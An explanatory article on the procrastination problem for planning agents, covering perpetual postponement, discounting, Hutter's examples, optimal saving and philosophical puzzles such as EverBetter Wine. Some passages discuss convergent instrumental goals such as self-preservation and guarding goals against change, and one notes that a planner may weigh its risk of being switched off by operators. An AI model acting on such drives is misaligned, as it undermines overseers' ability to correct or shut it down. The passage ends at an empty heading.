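# The procrastination problem for planning agents: how endless preparation can keep an agent from its goal

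## The problem and the terms needed to state it

The procrastination problem for planning agents is the risk that an agent that benefits from preparing before it acts will keep preparing and never act. The problem belongs to decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, and it comes up when people design or theorise about systems that plan.

The problem arises even in a simple case. An agent wants to make as many bricks as it can in a kiln that has unlimited room but can be fired only once. The kiln starts with enough clay for one brick. At each step, the agent can either fire the kiln or add clay for one more brick. Firing immediately yields one brick, while adding clay and then firing yields two, so the agent adds clay. It then faces the same choice with clay for two bricks, and adds more. Because adding clay before firing always yields one more brick than firing immediately,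 the agent keeps adding clay forever and never makes a brick.

This is perpetual postponement, a course of action in which the agent always prepares and never does what it was preparing for. The agent is not idle, since it works at every step and, measured only by clay, makes steady progress. It is not weak-willed either, because a weak-willed agent fails to press when it judges that it should, while the agent at the kiln judges that it should fetch and does so. It also need not share the human habit of giving too much weight to today's burdens.

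Ordinary procrastination often rests on a mistake that a person can find and correct. Tan (2026), in *Notes*, describes one such mistake, the "fake prerequisite". Tan put off answering an email about postdoctoral plans because a reply seemed to require working out a whole future first. Tan reports that noticing such prerequisites has made it easier to get unstuck. The agent at the kiln has no fake prerequisite to notice, because each trip really does add a brick to what the next press would yield.

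### Terms

Most of the terms come from decision theory and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards. In the kiln example, each brick is one unit of reward.

| Term | Meaning | At the kiln |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | A system that chooses actions by predicting their consequences and comparing them | The agent predicts one brick from pressing now and two from fetching first, and compares |
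| Terminal goal | What the agent wants for its own sake | Fired bricks |
| Goal action | An action that achieves the terminal goal, or part of it | Pressing the button |
| Preparatory action, or instrumental action | An action that matters to the agent only for what it makes possible later | Fetching clay |
| Policy | A rule that fixes what the agent does in every situation it may meet | "Fetch until there is clay for three bricks, then press" |
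| Stopping time | The step at which the agent ends its preparation and takes the goal action | The third step, under that policy |
| Value | The total reward an agent can expect from a situation, given how it will act from then on | At the start, three bricks under that policy and none under "always fetch" |
| Horizon | How many steps ahead the agent counts consequences | With a horizon of three steps, bricks fired at the fourth step count for nothing |
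| Discount factor | The number γ, at most 1, that multiplies a reward for each step of delay | With γ = 0.7, a brick one step away counts as 0.7 of a brick now |

The discount factor can also stand for the chance of surviving a step. Suppose the kiln has a 30 per cent chance of collapsing during each trip for clay. Then γ = 0.7, and a policy of fetching *n* times before pressing has the value

γⁿ × (*n* + 1).

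The value is 1 for no trips, 1.4 for one, 1.47 for two and about 1.37 for three, and it keeps falling after that. The best policy is to fetch twice and press at the third step, so a planner that delays the goal action may be acting optimally. Delay is a problem only if the planner also chooses to prepare at every later step. In the opening case the kiln never collapses, so γ is 1 and the value is *n* + 1, which has no maximum. The policy "always fetch" has a value of 0 at either discount factor.

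The clause "given how it will act from then on" in the definition of value is important and easy to miss. The agent in the opening case valued fetching at two bricks because it assumed it would press at the next step. It did not press, so two bricks was the value of a policy the agent never followed.

### Why good plans begin with preparation

A planner that behaves this badly is worth taking seriously because the case for preparing first is strong and applies to far more than kilns. *P₂B: Plan to P₂B Better* (Kumar and Kokotajlo, 2021), posted on the forum LessWrong on 24 October 2021, makes that case in a very general form, arguing that most good plans involve taking steps to make better plans.

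Kumar and Kokotajlo started from the idea of a convergent instrumental goal, something useful as a means to almost any terminal goal, as money and survival are. Steve Omohundro's "The Basic AI Drives" and Nick Bostrom's "The Superintelligent Will" had each listed several, and Kumar and Kokotajlo placed them all under a single maxim: "make there be more and/or better planning towards your goal." An agent can follow the maxim by making the planners that share its goal better at planning, for instance with new data or faster algorithms. It can also give those planners better options, such as more resources or a better location, or ensure that there are more of them. Self-preservation falls under the maxim because the agent is itself a planner with its goal. The maxim also covers self-improvement, resource acquisition and guarding one's goals against change. Even someone who glances up from a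 phone while walking through a building is following it, because a moment later they will know where the door handle is. The name P₂B stands for "Plan to P₂B Better" and contains itself because better planning includes planning how to plan better still.

The argument for the maxim is that a planner can "pass the buck". If no single obvious action or sequence of actions achieves the terminal goal, the planner can take a step that makes the goal easier to achieve, then hand the task on, usually to its own future self. Each handover brings the goal closer. Kumar and Kokotajlo add that this kind of planning corrects itself, since a planner with a poor model of the world or too few options can work on improving its model or finding more options.

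All of this is plausible, but the definition of "better" allows endless preparation. They count a planner as better placed if it is closer to the goal "and/or generally able to close distance faster". An agent can therefore keep improving its ability to close distance without ever getting closer. Every load of clay lets the agent at the kiln produce more bricks with one press, but the agent still hasn't made any. Each future self is better placed than the last and has the same reason to leave the pressing to the next.

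Kumar and Kokotajlo concede that one might call the general claim trivial, because they define "planner" and "better" so broadly, and they offer it more as a useful frame than as a discovery. A commenter on the post complained that one could just as easily reverse the explanation and say that improved planning serves the acquisition of resources. Which of them is more basic doesn't matter for postponement, because an agent can get stuck either improving its planning or acquiring resources.

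Other work has questioned whether the familiar goals are as convergent as the lists suggest. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, analyzes power in a formal decision-theoretic framework and concludes that the claim that agents will tend to seek it contains at least some truth but might be of limited use for prediction. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* contests goal preservation, arguing that an agent that abandons its goal does not, by doing so, fail to take a means required by any goal it has. If that is right, leaving a goal to a later self is riskier than it looks. An agent that fetches clay today relies on its later self still wanting bricks, and its skill at choosing means does not guarantee that it will.

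The essay *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* bears more directly on this problem. It argues that instrumental convergence does not come from the space of possible plans alone, so predicting bad outcomes requires a claim about how an AI will tend to select plans. "Psychology" here covers anything that affects how the system computes its next action, such as its goals, heuristics and optimisation algorithms. Likewise, every agent at the kiln can postpone its goal by making one more trip, but whether it does so forever depends on how it chooses, and agents with the same preferences about bricks may choose in different ways.

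### The planner that prepares forever

Kumar and Kokotajlo raise the objection themselves, under the heading "What about the procrastination paradox?" They grant that a planner which only ever improved its planning would not be very effective at achieving its goal.

Writers use the name "procrastination paradox" for different problems. In logic, it refers to a case in which each agent proves that a later agent will press the button and therefore doesn't press it itself. This can happen without any preparation, such as fetching clay. Agents that do prepare may delay for different reasons. One may keep fetching clay because each further trip brings some gain, another because it values pressing the button now and pressing it later equally, and a third because its deadline moves whenever it replans. A remedy for one of these agents may not help the others, so it helps to reserve "procrastination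 paradox" for the case in logic and to call endless preparation "perpetual postponement".

In reply to the objection, Kumar and Kokotajlo write that P₂B is the convergent instrumental goal but not the only strategy a planner should pursue. Whenever obvious actions lead directly towards the goal, they say, the planner should take them instead. They accept that the danger of preparing forever "can show up in some toy decision problems", but say it is not much of an issue for realistic planners in realistic cases, because an agent can pursue instrumental goals while watching for opportunities to achieve its terminal ones. They acknowledge, however, that agents quite often come to pursue means such as money as ends in themselves, which is a separate way for preparation to go wrong.

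Taken literally, the rule about obvious actions is too strong. At the kiln that may collapse, pressing is an obvious action that leads directly to bricks, so an agent following the rule would press at once and get one brick, when two trips and a press are worth 1.47. The rule fits a goal that an agent either achieves or does not. If the agent wanted only to have at least one brick, it should press immediately. Kumar and Kokotajlo note that their talk of passing the buck makes goals sound like this, and that more typical goals come in degrees. For those goals, the literal rule ends postponement by forbidding useful preparation along with the useless kind. Perhaps they mean only that the planner should act when acting is better than preparing further. That is surely right, but it leaves the decision to the planner's own comparison, which kept the agent fetching in the opening case.

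Readers of the post disagreed over whether "planning better" already includes acting. One commenter took "planning" to mean only making a plan, not executing it. Textbook usage gives this some support, since LaValle (2020) distinguishes the planner from the machine that executes the plan, though he also describes an arrangement in which the plan itself encodes that machine. Kumar and Kokotajlo use the word more broadly, counting following a plan as part of planning ("planning-acting", in their admittedly clunky phrase). Among the ways of giving a planner better options, they list having it take steps in an object-level plan, which is a plan aimed at the goal itself.

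Another commenter pointed out that if planning includes realising when more thought is worth less than some value now, then P₂B already includes achieving the terminal goal, and an agent that did only P₂B would be doing the best it could. The objection about preparing forever would then rest on a misunderstanding. But the commenter guessed that the slogan was meant more narrowly, as planning with the sole aim of improving one's planning. The person who replied in the thread agreed, and added that the best way to achieve almost any goal is to focus mostly on P₂B and "just devote a tiny amount of cognitive effort every once in a while" to the goal itself.

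Even if the wide definition counts the press as part of planning, it remains open whether a given planner will ever select it. A commenter on the post pointed out that an optimal policy could be written down as a table with an action for every situation. An agent that ran on the table could not improve its planning, even though optimal policies tend to seek power and to stay in existence. Someone replied that, on the post's definition, anything that acts like a planner is one. Whether or not this agent counts as a planner, its postponement is a question of fact, because it will press only if the table lists "press" for a situation it actually reaches.

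The thread is also somewhat vague about what keeping watch means. The agent in the post looks out for opportunities constantly, while the agent in the reply thinks about the goal a little, now and then. These procedures take different amounts of effort, and occasional checks may miss an opportunity that lasts for only one step. The post contains no worked decision problem and no procedure for watching. It became one of six posts in a sequence on agency. Kokotajlo (2021) later noted in *Agency: What it is and why it matters* that finishing the sequence was no longer a priority because other people seemed to be writing good work of a similar kind.

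The reply claims that realistic planners mostly escape perpetual postponement and that keeping watch for the goal is what saves them. These claims need separate tests because either could be true without the other. At the kiln that may collapse, an agent that settled at the outset on two trips and a press would escape without watching for anything, because the risk of losing the kiln limits how much preparation is worthwhile. The agent in the opening case does keep watch, but at every step it looks at the button, works out how many bricks a press would bring, and goes to fetch more clay.

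## Decision problems in which one more step of preparation always pays

The agent in the opening case never fires the kiln because no time to press is the best one. Other planners face the same trouble if the reward for waiting grows fast enough to outweigh the cost of delay, and one formula is enough to test for it. Let G(t) be what the goal action yields when the agent takes it after t steps of preparation, and let γ be the discount factor. Stopping at step t is then worth

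F(t) = γᵗ × G(t).

An agent that never stops gets 0. At the kiln, G(t) is t + 1.

A planner that knows F, the value of acting after a given amount of preparation, can act when F is highest. If F has no maximum, because it grows without bound or approaches a limit it never reaches, the planner may postpone forever. It could still settle for a good stopping time, even though none is best. But many planners choose step by step, comparing acting now with waiting one step and then acting. If F always rises, waiting is better in every such comparison.

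### Two buttons and a holiday

Suppose γ = 1, so that delay carries no penalty and F is the same as G. Suppose also that a button works only once and yields t if the agent presses it at step t. As in the opening case of the kiln, the agent waits at every step and ends with nothing.

An agent can wait forever even when the payoff is bounded. For example, suppose pressing a button at step t yields 1 − (1/2)ᵗ, which is 0 at step 0, then 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, always less than 1. By step 10 the payoff is above 0.999, and further waiting can add less than 0.001. Each step still adds something, so an agent that waits whenever waiting yields more never presses the button and gets nothing.

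Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, uses a reward of the same kind. His agent receives nothing until it first switches from one action to another, and switching at cycle k gives a single reward of (k − 1)/k. An agent that lives for m cycles does best to switch at the last one. As m grows without limit, so does the best time to switch, and an immortal agent never switches, although it could have had a reward as close to 1 as it liked. Hutter attributes the failure to measuring performance by total or average reward, which treats early and late rewards alike. He thinks this may be acceptable in a finite life but can be catastrophic in an infinite one.

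An earlier example of his involves a longer-lasting reward. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, develops AIXI, a theoretical agent that starts out ignorant of its environment and plans with unlimited computing power. Under the heading "Immortal agents are lazy" he describes an agent that can earn s² days of holiday by working s days in a row. A day of holiday is worth 1 and a day of work is worth 0, so G(s) = s². (The heading is a little unfair, as the immortal agent turns out to work every day of its life.)

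An agent that knows it will live for m days should do all its work at the start and stop once it has earned enough holiday to fill the rest of its life. It should therefore work for s days, where s + s² = m. In a life of 110 days, it would work for 10 days and be on holiday for 100. Splitting up the work would give it less holiday. If it repeatedly worked for two days and then rested for four, it would be on holiday for only two days in three, or about 73 of the 110.

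With a life of 10,100 days, the agent works for 100 and rests for 10,000. With 1,001,000 days, it works for 1,000 and rests for a million. As its life gets longer, the share spent working shrinks towards zero, but the first day of rest comes later. An agent with no last day, which at each step does whatever would be best for every sufficiently long life, works every day and never rests. Its plan is the limit of the finite plans, which are all excellent, but its total reward is 0, which Hutter calls "obviously the worst possible behavior".

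The immortal agent also had good alternatives. It could have worked one day and rested one, worked two and rested four, worked three and rested nine, and so on. In the long run, almost all its days would have been holidays.

More knowledge would not have helped the agent in Hutter's example, because it already knows exactly how its environment works. AIXI would have to discover the rule by trial and error, and Hutter expects that it would then behave the same way, so it would probably fail because it had learned the rule. In this example, a day's reward can depend on choices made arbitrarily far back, and Hutter conjectures that agents with unlimited horizons behave correctly in environments where the past has less influence. He leaves open whether the choice of horizon is a marginal or a central issue for planning in AI systems generally.

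### When discounting gives a best time to stop

With γ below 1, waiting one more step is worthwhile only if the yield grows enough to offset the discount, so G(t + 1)/G(t) must exceed 1/γ. For γ = 0.95, the yield must rise by more than 5.26 per cent in the coming step.

The button that pays t passes this test up to step 19. Its payoff rises by 10 per cent between steps 10 and 11, and by 5.6 per cent between steps 18 and 19. Between steps 19 and 20 it rises by exactly 1/19 (5.26 per cent), so pressing at either step has the same discounted value, about 7.2. Waiting beyond step 20 lowers the value. A payoff of t³ grows roughly three times as fast in percentage terms and passes the test until step 58. Any payoff of the form tᵏ peaks somewhere near k/ln(1/γ) steps, however large k is, because its percentage growth shrinks towards zero.

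The table gives the best stopping time for four payoffs, with the value of F at that time in brackets.

| Payoff G(t) | γ = 1 | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | None | Steps 19 and 20 (7.2) | Steps 9 and 10 (3.5) |
| 1 − (1/2)ᵗ | None | Step 4 (0.76) | Step 3 (0.64) |
| t³ | None | Step 58 (about 9,960) | Step 28 (about 1,150) |
| 1.1ᵗ | None | None | Step 0 (1) |

The last row behaves differently because its payoff grows by a fixed percentage, so it passes the test either at every step or at none. If the payoff grows 10 per cent a step and γ = 0.95, each step multiplies F by 1.1 × 0.95 = 1.045, and the agent never has a reason to stop preparing. With γ = 0.9, the multiplier is 0.99, so the agent should act at once.

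Discounting also leads Hutter's worker to take its holiday. If γ = 0.95 and the agent may take only one holiday, it does best to work for seven days and rest for 49, for a total discounted reward of about 12.8. The longest holidays add little more, because their final days are so heavily discounted.

If γ is the chance of surviving each step, an agent in the case of 10 per cent growth runs a 5 per cent risk of losing everything at each step, and more likely than not it will have lost everything by step 14. Its chance of reaching step 100 is about 0.6 per cent. The reward for taking the goal action at that step is about 13,800, so the expected reward of waiting until then is about 82, compared with 1 for acting at once. A planner that ranks its options by expected reward is therefore correct, by that standard, to prefer waiting for step 100 to acting now. By the same standard it should prefer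 step 200 to step 100, and an agent that keeps postponing the goal action for this reason is certain to end up with nothing.

An agent that cared about how many times its yield had doubled, and counted ruin as zero, would face a payoff proportional to t and would stop at step 19 or 20. This does not show that expected reward is the wrong standard for such gambles, because that agent has a different G. Both agents face the same risk, but it stops only the one for which further gains matter less and less.

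#### Conditions that guarantee a best policy

Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, draws on a theorem by Lattimore and Hutter to give conditions under which the problem cannot arise. Every environment has an optimal policy if rewards stay within fixed bounds, there are finitely many possible actions, observations and rewards, and the discounts on all future steps add up to a finite number.

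In a simple stopping problem, if G never exceeds some bound B, then F(t) is at most γᵗ × B, which shrinks towards zero. After some step, stopping is therefore always worth less than it was at an earlier step, so F must reach its highest value at one of the finitely many steps up to that point.

If one of these conditions is dropped, there may again be no best option. Hutter's worker has two actions and rewards of only 0 or 1, but without discounting it has no best time to stop working. The payoff that grows by 10 per cent is properly discounted but unbounded. The number of actions also matters. Suppose an agent may name any whole number n and immediately receives 1 − (1/2)ⁿ. The payoff is bounded, but a larger n always earns more, so the problem has no best option even though it involves no delay.

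#### What the discount costs

A discount factor imposes a time scale on the agent, as Hutter pointed out in 2003, and someone has to choose it. Hutter later estimated that an agent with γ = 0.95 will not plan more than about 10 to 20 cycles ahead. The estimate assumes bounded rewards, so it does not apply to the agent facing a payoff of t³, which can sensibly look as far as step 58. Hutter also remarks that looking about five cycles ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but definitely not for chess, and that for any horizon there is a task that needs a longer one.

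Moving γ closer to 1, the obvious response, also delays the best time to stop. For the button whose reward is t, the best time is step 99 or 100 with γ = 0.99 and step 999 or 1,000 with γ = 0.999. With γ = 1 there is no best step, because waiting one more always increases the reward. A designer who wants an agent to prepare for long projects has to accept that it will also wait a long time before pressing a button like this one.

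Hutter prefers discounts that let an agent look further ahead as it ages. If a reward at cycle k has the weight 1/(k(k + 1)), an agent of age k looks roughly k cycles ahead, much as people seldom plan for more years than they have lived. This works for his rewards, which lie between 0 and 1, but when payoffs grow over time it limits delay less than the usual discount γᵗ does. With Hutter's weights, a payoff of t² is worth t²/(t(t + 1)), or t/(t + 1), which keeps rising towards 1 without reaching it, and the value of a payoff of t³ grows without bound. Under the usual discount, both values eventually fall, so further delay stops being worthwhile.

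The usual discount also has the advantage of keeping an agent's plans consistent over time. An agent that has reached step 10 divides the value of every remaining option by the same γ¹⁰, so their ranking doesn't change. If it planned at the start to press at step 19, it still wants to press when step 19 comes. Agents that always look a fixed number of steps ahead can lack this consistency.

All of this assumes that the planner looks at the whole of F. An agent that only compares one step with the next can also stop too soon. Suppose a course of training adds nothing until the agent completes it, so that G is 1 up to step 4 and 10 from step 5 on. The next step brings no gain, so an agent that looks no further acts immediately and gets 1. Waiting until step 5 is worth 0.95⁵ × 10, or about 7.7.

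### Saving, where the agent can act a little while it prepares

In the problems so far, the agent has to choose between preparing and acting at each step. A saver can do both, by spending part of their wealth each year and leaving the rest to grow. This might seem to end the problem, since the saver no longer has to give up the goal entirely to prepare for it. Economists have studied this case since Frank Ramsey's 1928 work on optimal saving.

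The standard model needs three quantities:

- r is the yearly return on wealth.
- ρ is the yearly rate at which the agent discounts future enjoyment, so γ is roughly 1 − ρ.
- η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its worth. When consumption rises by 1 per cent, the worth of one further unit falls by about η per cent.

Suppose the agent consumes one unit less this year and saves it. Next year it has 1 + r units to consume. Each of them counts for less than a unit would have counted this year, by ρ because it comes later, and by η × g because the agent is richer by then, where g is the rate at which its consumption grows. On an optimal plan no such shift can bring a gain in either direction, so r = ρ + ηg, and consumption must grow at the rate

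g = (r − ρ)/η.

Wealth, meanwhile, grows at r minus the share that the agent consumes. If consumption and wealth are to keep pace with each other for ever, both must grow at g, and so the share of wealth consumed each year is

r − (r − ρ)/η.

If r = 5 per cent and ρ = 1 per cent, an agent with η = 2 consumes 3 per cent of its wealth each year, starting now, and its consumption grows by 2 per cent a year. With η = 0.5, the same formula gives consumption growth of 8 per cent a year and a consumption share of minus 3 per cent of wealth. Consumption cannot be negative, and wealth that grows by at most 5 per cent a year cannot fund consumption that grows by 8 per cent a year for ever, so the agent has no best plan.

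The formula for F shows why. Suppose the agent saves everything until year t and then spends it all at once. With η = 0.5, its enjoyment grows with the square root of what it spends, so a 5 per cent return raises that enjoyment by about 2.5 per cent for each year it waits. The discount takes off only 1 per cent a year, so F rises by about 1.5 per cent a year without end, just as it did for the payoff that grew by 10 per cent a step. When η is below 1, waiting another year raises F whenever (1 − η) × r is greater than ρ, and the formula for the share turns negative under the same condition. With these rates of return and discounting, the condition holds when η is below 0.8.

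If the agent has a last day, a best plan exists again. The table shows what share of its wealth the agent consumes at the start if it intends to spend everything by the end.

| Years to live | η = 2 | η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.9 per cent | 0.86 per cent |
| 100 | 3.2 per cent | 0.16 per cent |
| 200 | 3.0 per cent | 0.007 per cent |
| No end | 3 per cent | No best plan |

With η = 2, the length of the agent's life soon stops mattering. With η = 0.5, the longer the agent's life, the less it consumes at the start and the more it saves to consume near the end. These plans converge on consuming nothing, much as the plans of Hutter's workers converge on endless work. The chance to act a little each year therefore helps only an agent that wants to spread its consumption out. An agent with η = 0.5 has little reason to do so, because it is nearly as happy with one enormous feast as with many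 good dinners.

η may not be that low. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, an essay on whether donors should invest and give later, originally assumed η = 1. A reply under it reworks the sums for higher values and notes that the charity evaluator GiveWell sometimes uses 1.59. With the rates above, that value means consuming about 2.5 per cent of wealth a year. When η is greater than 1, the donor has a best time to give, which depends on η and on how fast investments and incomes grow.

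In an example with invented figures, a donor's fund grows by 5 per cent a year and the recipient's income by 2 per cent, and the fund is now worth a tenth of that yearly income. If η = 1, the good that the gift would do keeps growing for as long as the donor waits. If η = 2, the gift does the most good after about 54 years, when the fund has grown to half the recipient's yearly income. Further growth in the gift adds less and less, while the recipient becomes better off and needs it less.

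#### The indefinitely postponed splurge

Ramsey, and later Tjalling Koopmans, asked how much a whole society should save if it does not discount the future, that is, count people's enjoyment for less because they live later. Many economists regard such discounting as unethical. *Population, Impartiality and Sustainability in the Neoclassical Growth Model* (Shiell, 2005) describes both attempts. Without discounting, total enjoyment over an endless future is often infinite, so we cannot rank plans by their totals. Ramsey instead added up how far each plan falls short of "bliss", the highest attainable level of enjoyment. Koopmans replaced bliss with the "golden rule", the highest level that an economy can sustain indefinitely. He found an optimal plan if every generation counts equally, but showed that none exists if every person counts equally and the population grows exponentially.

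Saving gives later people a steady return, but it also builds up capital that some generation could run down in a splurge of consumption. When the population is growing, a later splurge can be shared by more people. If it grows by 1 per cent a year, postponing the splurge by 70 years doubles the number of people who can share in it. Waiting is therefore always better, so the splurge never happens, and in the limit society saves everything. Koopmans called this "the paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge".

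In terms of F, population growth works like a discount factor above 1. Shiell's version of the model limits both capital per head and the enjoyment one person can get from consuming, but F still has no maximum because the number of people can grow without limit. Limits to growth can therefore rule out perpetual postponement only if they apply to the whole yield.

Shiell proposes to rule out every plan under which consumption falls at some point. Since a splurge must end in such a fall, the agent no longer has a reason to save for one, and consumption under the best remaining plan rises steadily towards the golden rule level. He describes this as a contract in which early generations make sacrifices to build capital and later ones agree to consume no more than the golden rule level. Under this contract more consumption is not always better, which some will find hard to accept. The ban also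 works only if the agent can fall back on a steady stream of consumption. At the kiln, where the agent can fire only once, the goal is itself a splurge, so the ban would rule it out.

People disagree about what such results show. Koopmans held that ethical principles need mathematical screening to find out whether anyone could carry them out. In a discussion of his work in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, one participant objected to the idea that mathematics can dictate how people weigh the future. The participant argued that if time ran back without limit as well as forward, the same reasoning would allow a stationary economy only a discount rate of exactly zero, leaving people no choice. The participant accepted the mathematics but thought the conclusion fallacious. The saver with η = 0.5 raises the same question. One answer is that something is wrong with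 its preferences. Another is that no investment returns 5 per cent a year for ever, and that the preferences would cause no trouble in a more realistic world. The second answer seems better for savers, but it is less reassuring for an agent whose own model of the world contains the unrealistic assumption, since the agent will plan by that model.

### Limits to growth, risk of loss and finite lives

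No physical process can compound for ever. An agent that spreads out in every direction at a fixed top speed can reach a volume of space that grows as t³, and any constant discount, however slight, eventually outweighs that growth. An agent confined to one place faces tighter limits because, as Leike notes, a physical system of finite volume and finite average energy can hold only a finite amount of information. If the yield of the goal action depends only on the state of such a system, G can take only finitely many values. One of the values it takes must be the highest, so a best stopping time exists even with γ = 1. The button that yields 1 − (1/2)ᵗ could not exist in such a system, because its yield would have to take infinitely many different values.

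This supports Kumar and Kokotajlo's suggestion that perpetual postponement belongs mainly to toy problems, but only if the postponement is literally endless. An agent with a payoff of t³ and a one-in-a-million risk of ruin each year does best to act after about three million years, so for anyone who wants bricks, it is little better than an agent that never fires the kiln.

Risk does not reliably stop an agent from preparing forever, because the agent can often reduce it. Typical preparations, such as gathering resources, making repairs and storing backup copies, make further preparation safer. Suppose that the chance of losing everything is 1 in 4 at the first step, 1 in 9 at the second, 1 in 16 at the third, and so on. The agent then has an even chance of surviving forever, so F is never less than half of G, and for the button whose reward is t, F has no maximum. A discount that reflects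 impatience alone does not weaken as the agent prepares. If a designer is relying on γ to make an agent act, it matters whether γ describes the agent's preferences or the dangers around it, since an agent that is good at preparing will tend to remove the dangers.

An agent with a finite lifespan always has a best time to stop preparing, because it has only finitely many steps to choose from. For the button whose reward is t when pressed at step t, the best time is the last step, and an agent that overestimates its lifespan by even one step gets nothing. Agents seldom know their lifespan that precisely. Hutter observes that how long people are willing to run an agent usually depends on the quality of its output, and he argues that an agent should therefore not delay good results too long for a marginal gain. This matters especially during preparation, because operators are more likely to switch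 off an agent that has nothing to show for its time, so its chance of surviving the next step falls as preparation continues. A planner that accounts for this will stop preparing sooner than one that treats the risk of being switched off as constant.

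## What to choose when no stopping time is best

An agent whose payoff has no best stopping time still has to do something, and "do whatever is best" no longer picks anything out. Philosophers have argued about this since the 1980s, mostly through stories about wine, hell and apples. The argument they want to escape has four steps:

1. At every step, waiting one more step and then acting is better than acting now.
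2. A rational agent takes the better of its options.
3. So a rational agent waits at every step.
4. An agent that waits at every step never acts, and so ends up with the worst result open to it.

The mistake is in the inference to line 3. In line 1, as at the kiln, waiting is better only as the first part of a plan that ends in acting, and the agent drops that plan at the next step. Line 3 would follow only if waiting were better given what the agent will do afterwards. Waiting is not better for an agent that always waits, because such an agent gets nothing and would get something by acting.

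When the payoff for pressing the button always rises, no policy makes the best choice at every step given the agent's own later choices, so having the agent predict those choices and respond to them does not solve the problem. Suppose the agent would press at step 10. That is right only if it would never press later, since a later press has a higher payoff. But if the agent at step 11 knew it would never press later, it should press then, so waiting at step 10 would have been better. Suppose instead that it would not press at any step. Then waiting is worth nothing, and it should press immediately.

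### Wine, hell and a charitable trust

John Pollock's version of the problem, from a 1983 paper in the journal *Noûs*, is about when to drink a bottle of EverBetter Wine. A fine wine improves for a while and then goes bad, but EverBetter Wine improves forever. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reprints the puzzle without an answer.

Pollock's drinker loses only a bottle of wine, but in Edward Gracely's 1988 puzzle, retold in Futility Closet's *The Devil's Game* (2012), waiting is itself painful. Ms C is in hell, and the devil lets her play once for a place in heaven. Her chance of winning is 1/2 if she plays today, 2/3 if she plays tomorrow, and so on. After a year it is about 0.997268, and one more day adds only 0.000007. Because heaven is infinitely good, even that small increase seems worth another day of torment. Gracely thought that waiting forever would be self-defeating, since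 she would "stay forever in a place in order to increase her chances of leaving it".

If heaven is infinitely good, a half chance of it has infinite expected value, as does every better chance, so no day has a higher expected value than another. With finite stakes, the puzzle goes away. If the difference between winning and losing were worth a million days of torment, Ms C should play at about day 1,000, when another day's improvement in her chances stops being worth another day in hell.

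Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, describe a case where the problem arises without an infinite prize. Donald arrives in Purgatory, and God offers him two days in Heaven for one day in Hell. Heaven is as pleasant as Hell is unpleasant, so he accepts. As he is about to leave Hell, God offers him the same terms again, with the days he has earned saved for later. He accepts every time, so he spends eternity in Hell while the number of days he is owed in Heaven keeps growing. Donald's error, they argue, is to weigh each offer without considering which later offers he will accept.

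They also mention a variant they call realistic, published by Landesman in 1995, about when to end a charitable trust. If the trust's fund always grows faster than the cost of saving a life, there is no best year to spend the money, as with the donor whose gift does more good the longer it grows. Each board of trustees can pass on a larger fund than it received, and the trust may never save anyone.

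A coin game is a harsher test because waiting can destroy what the agent already has. The agent starts with a stake of 1 and may stop before any flip. Heads triples the stake, and tails ends the game with nothing. Each flip multiplies the expected payoff by 1.5, so ten flips have an expected payoff of 57.7. But the agent has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving all ten, in which case it leaves with 59,049. An agent that flips whenever one more flip raises its expected payoff never chooses to stop, so it is certain to lose everything, and it has a three in four chance of doing so within two flips.

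### Close to the best, or good enough

All the proposed answers have the agent follow a stopping rule that does worse than some rule that stops later. This is unavoidable when the payoff always rises, because the agent could always do better by stopping one step later. The answers therefore differ in their justification for accepting such a rule.

One reason to accept a near-best choice is that the agent has little left to gain by waiting. A choice is near-best if its value falls short of the upper limit by no more than a margin fixed in advance. Suppose pressing the button at step t yields a value of 1 − (1/2)ᵗ, so the upper limit is 1. With a margin of 0.01, the agent should press at step 7, where the value is about 0.992, because at step 6 it is only about 0.984.

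The problem doesn't determine how small the margin should be. With a margin of 0.001 the agent would press at step 10, and with a margin of a millionth it would press at step 20. Since waiting carries no penalty, a smaller margin is always better, so there is no best margin either. This does little harm here, because an agent that settles on 0.01 can never have a regret of more than 0.01.

The complaint is much more serious when the payoff has no upper limit, because there is then no limit for a choice to come close to. Arntzenius and colleagues imagine that God lets you choose any finite lifespan. If the value of a longer life levels off towards some limit, they advise picking a very large number. If value grows in proportion to length, they think even this vague advice is unavailable, except relative to some arbitrary threshold. One can only rank the choices, so asking for two years is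 better than asking for one.

Picking a large number of flips is terrible advice in the coin game. A hundred flips have an expected payoff of about 4 × 10¹⁷, but the agent survives them only about once in 10³⁰ games. Settling for a chance close to certainty doesn't help Ms C either. She can get within 0.01 of certainty by playing on day 99, but if heaven is infinitely good, the 0.01 chance she gives up is also worth infinitely much.

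Satisficing, which means accepting an option because it is good enough, does not require an upper limit. Tenenbaum, in *Acting and satisficing*, describes a man who buys a decent pair of shoes at the second shop he visits. When a friend points out that Toronto has dozens more shops and that he would very probably find a nicer, cheaper pair, he replies that these are good enough. One could defend him by saying that more searching would be a nuisance, but then he is taking that nuisance into account and doing what is best overall. That defense does not work for stopping at a button if waiting has no drawbacks, so the agent has to be willing to pass up an improvement it could get just by waiting.

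Andreou (2023), in *Instrumental rationality and proceeding acceptably over time*, objects that "good enough" is too lax a standard when something great is available. She discusses Warren Quinn's self-torturer, who wears a device that gives her a constant electric shock. Each time she turns it up, by an amount she can barely feel, she earns a large sum, say $100,000. Each increase seems worth the money, but together they add up to agony that she would pay to undo. If stopping at setting 0 would be satisfactory and stopping at setting 20 would be great, Andreou thinks it would be irrational to stop at 0. She proposes that when every option has a better one, an acceptable option must fall squarely within the highest available category, using rough categories such as "terrible", "satisfactory" and "great".

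This works well for the self-torturer and for the button that pays 1 − (1/2)ᵗ, where every late step is plainly great. It helps less with the button that pays *t*. Andreou restricts her proposal to cases with finitely many categories, and an agent that keeps finding higher ones as the payoff grows has no top category to aim for. In the coin game, the difficulty is risk. An agent that regards a stake of 27 as good enough needs three heads in a row, which it gets one time in eight, while an agent that regards its opening stake of 1 as good enough never flips. The agent therefore has to decide how much risk to accept before it can sensibly decide what counts as enough.

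### Fixing the date in advance

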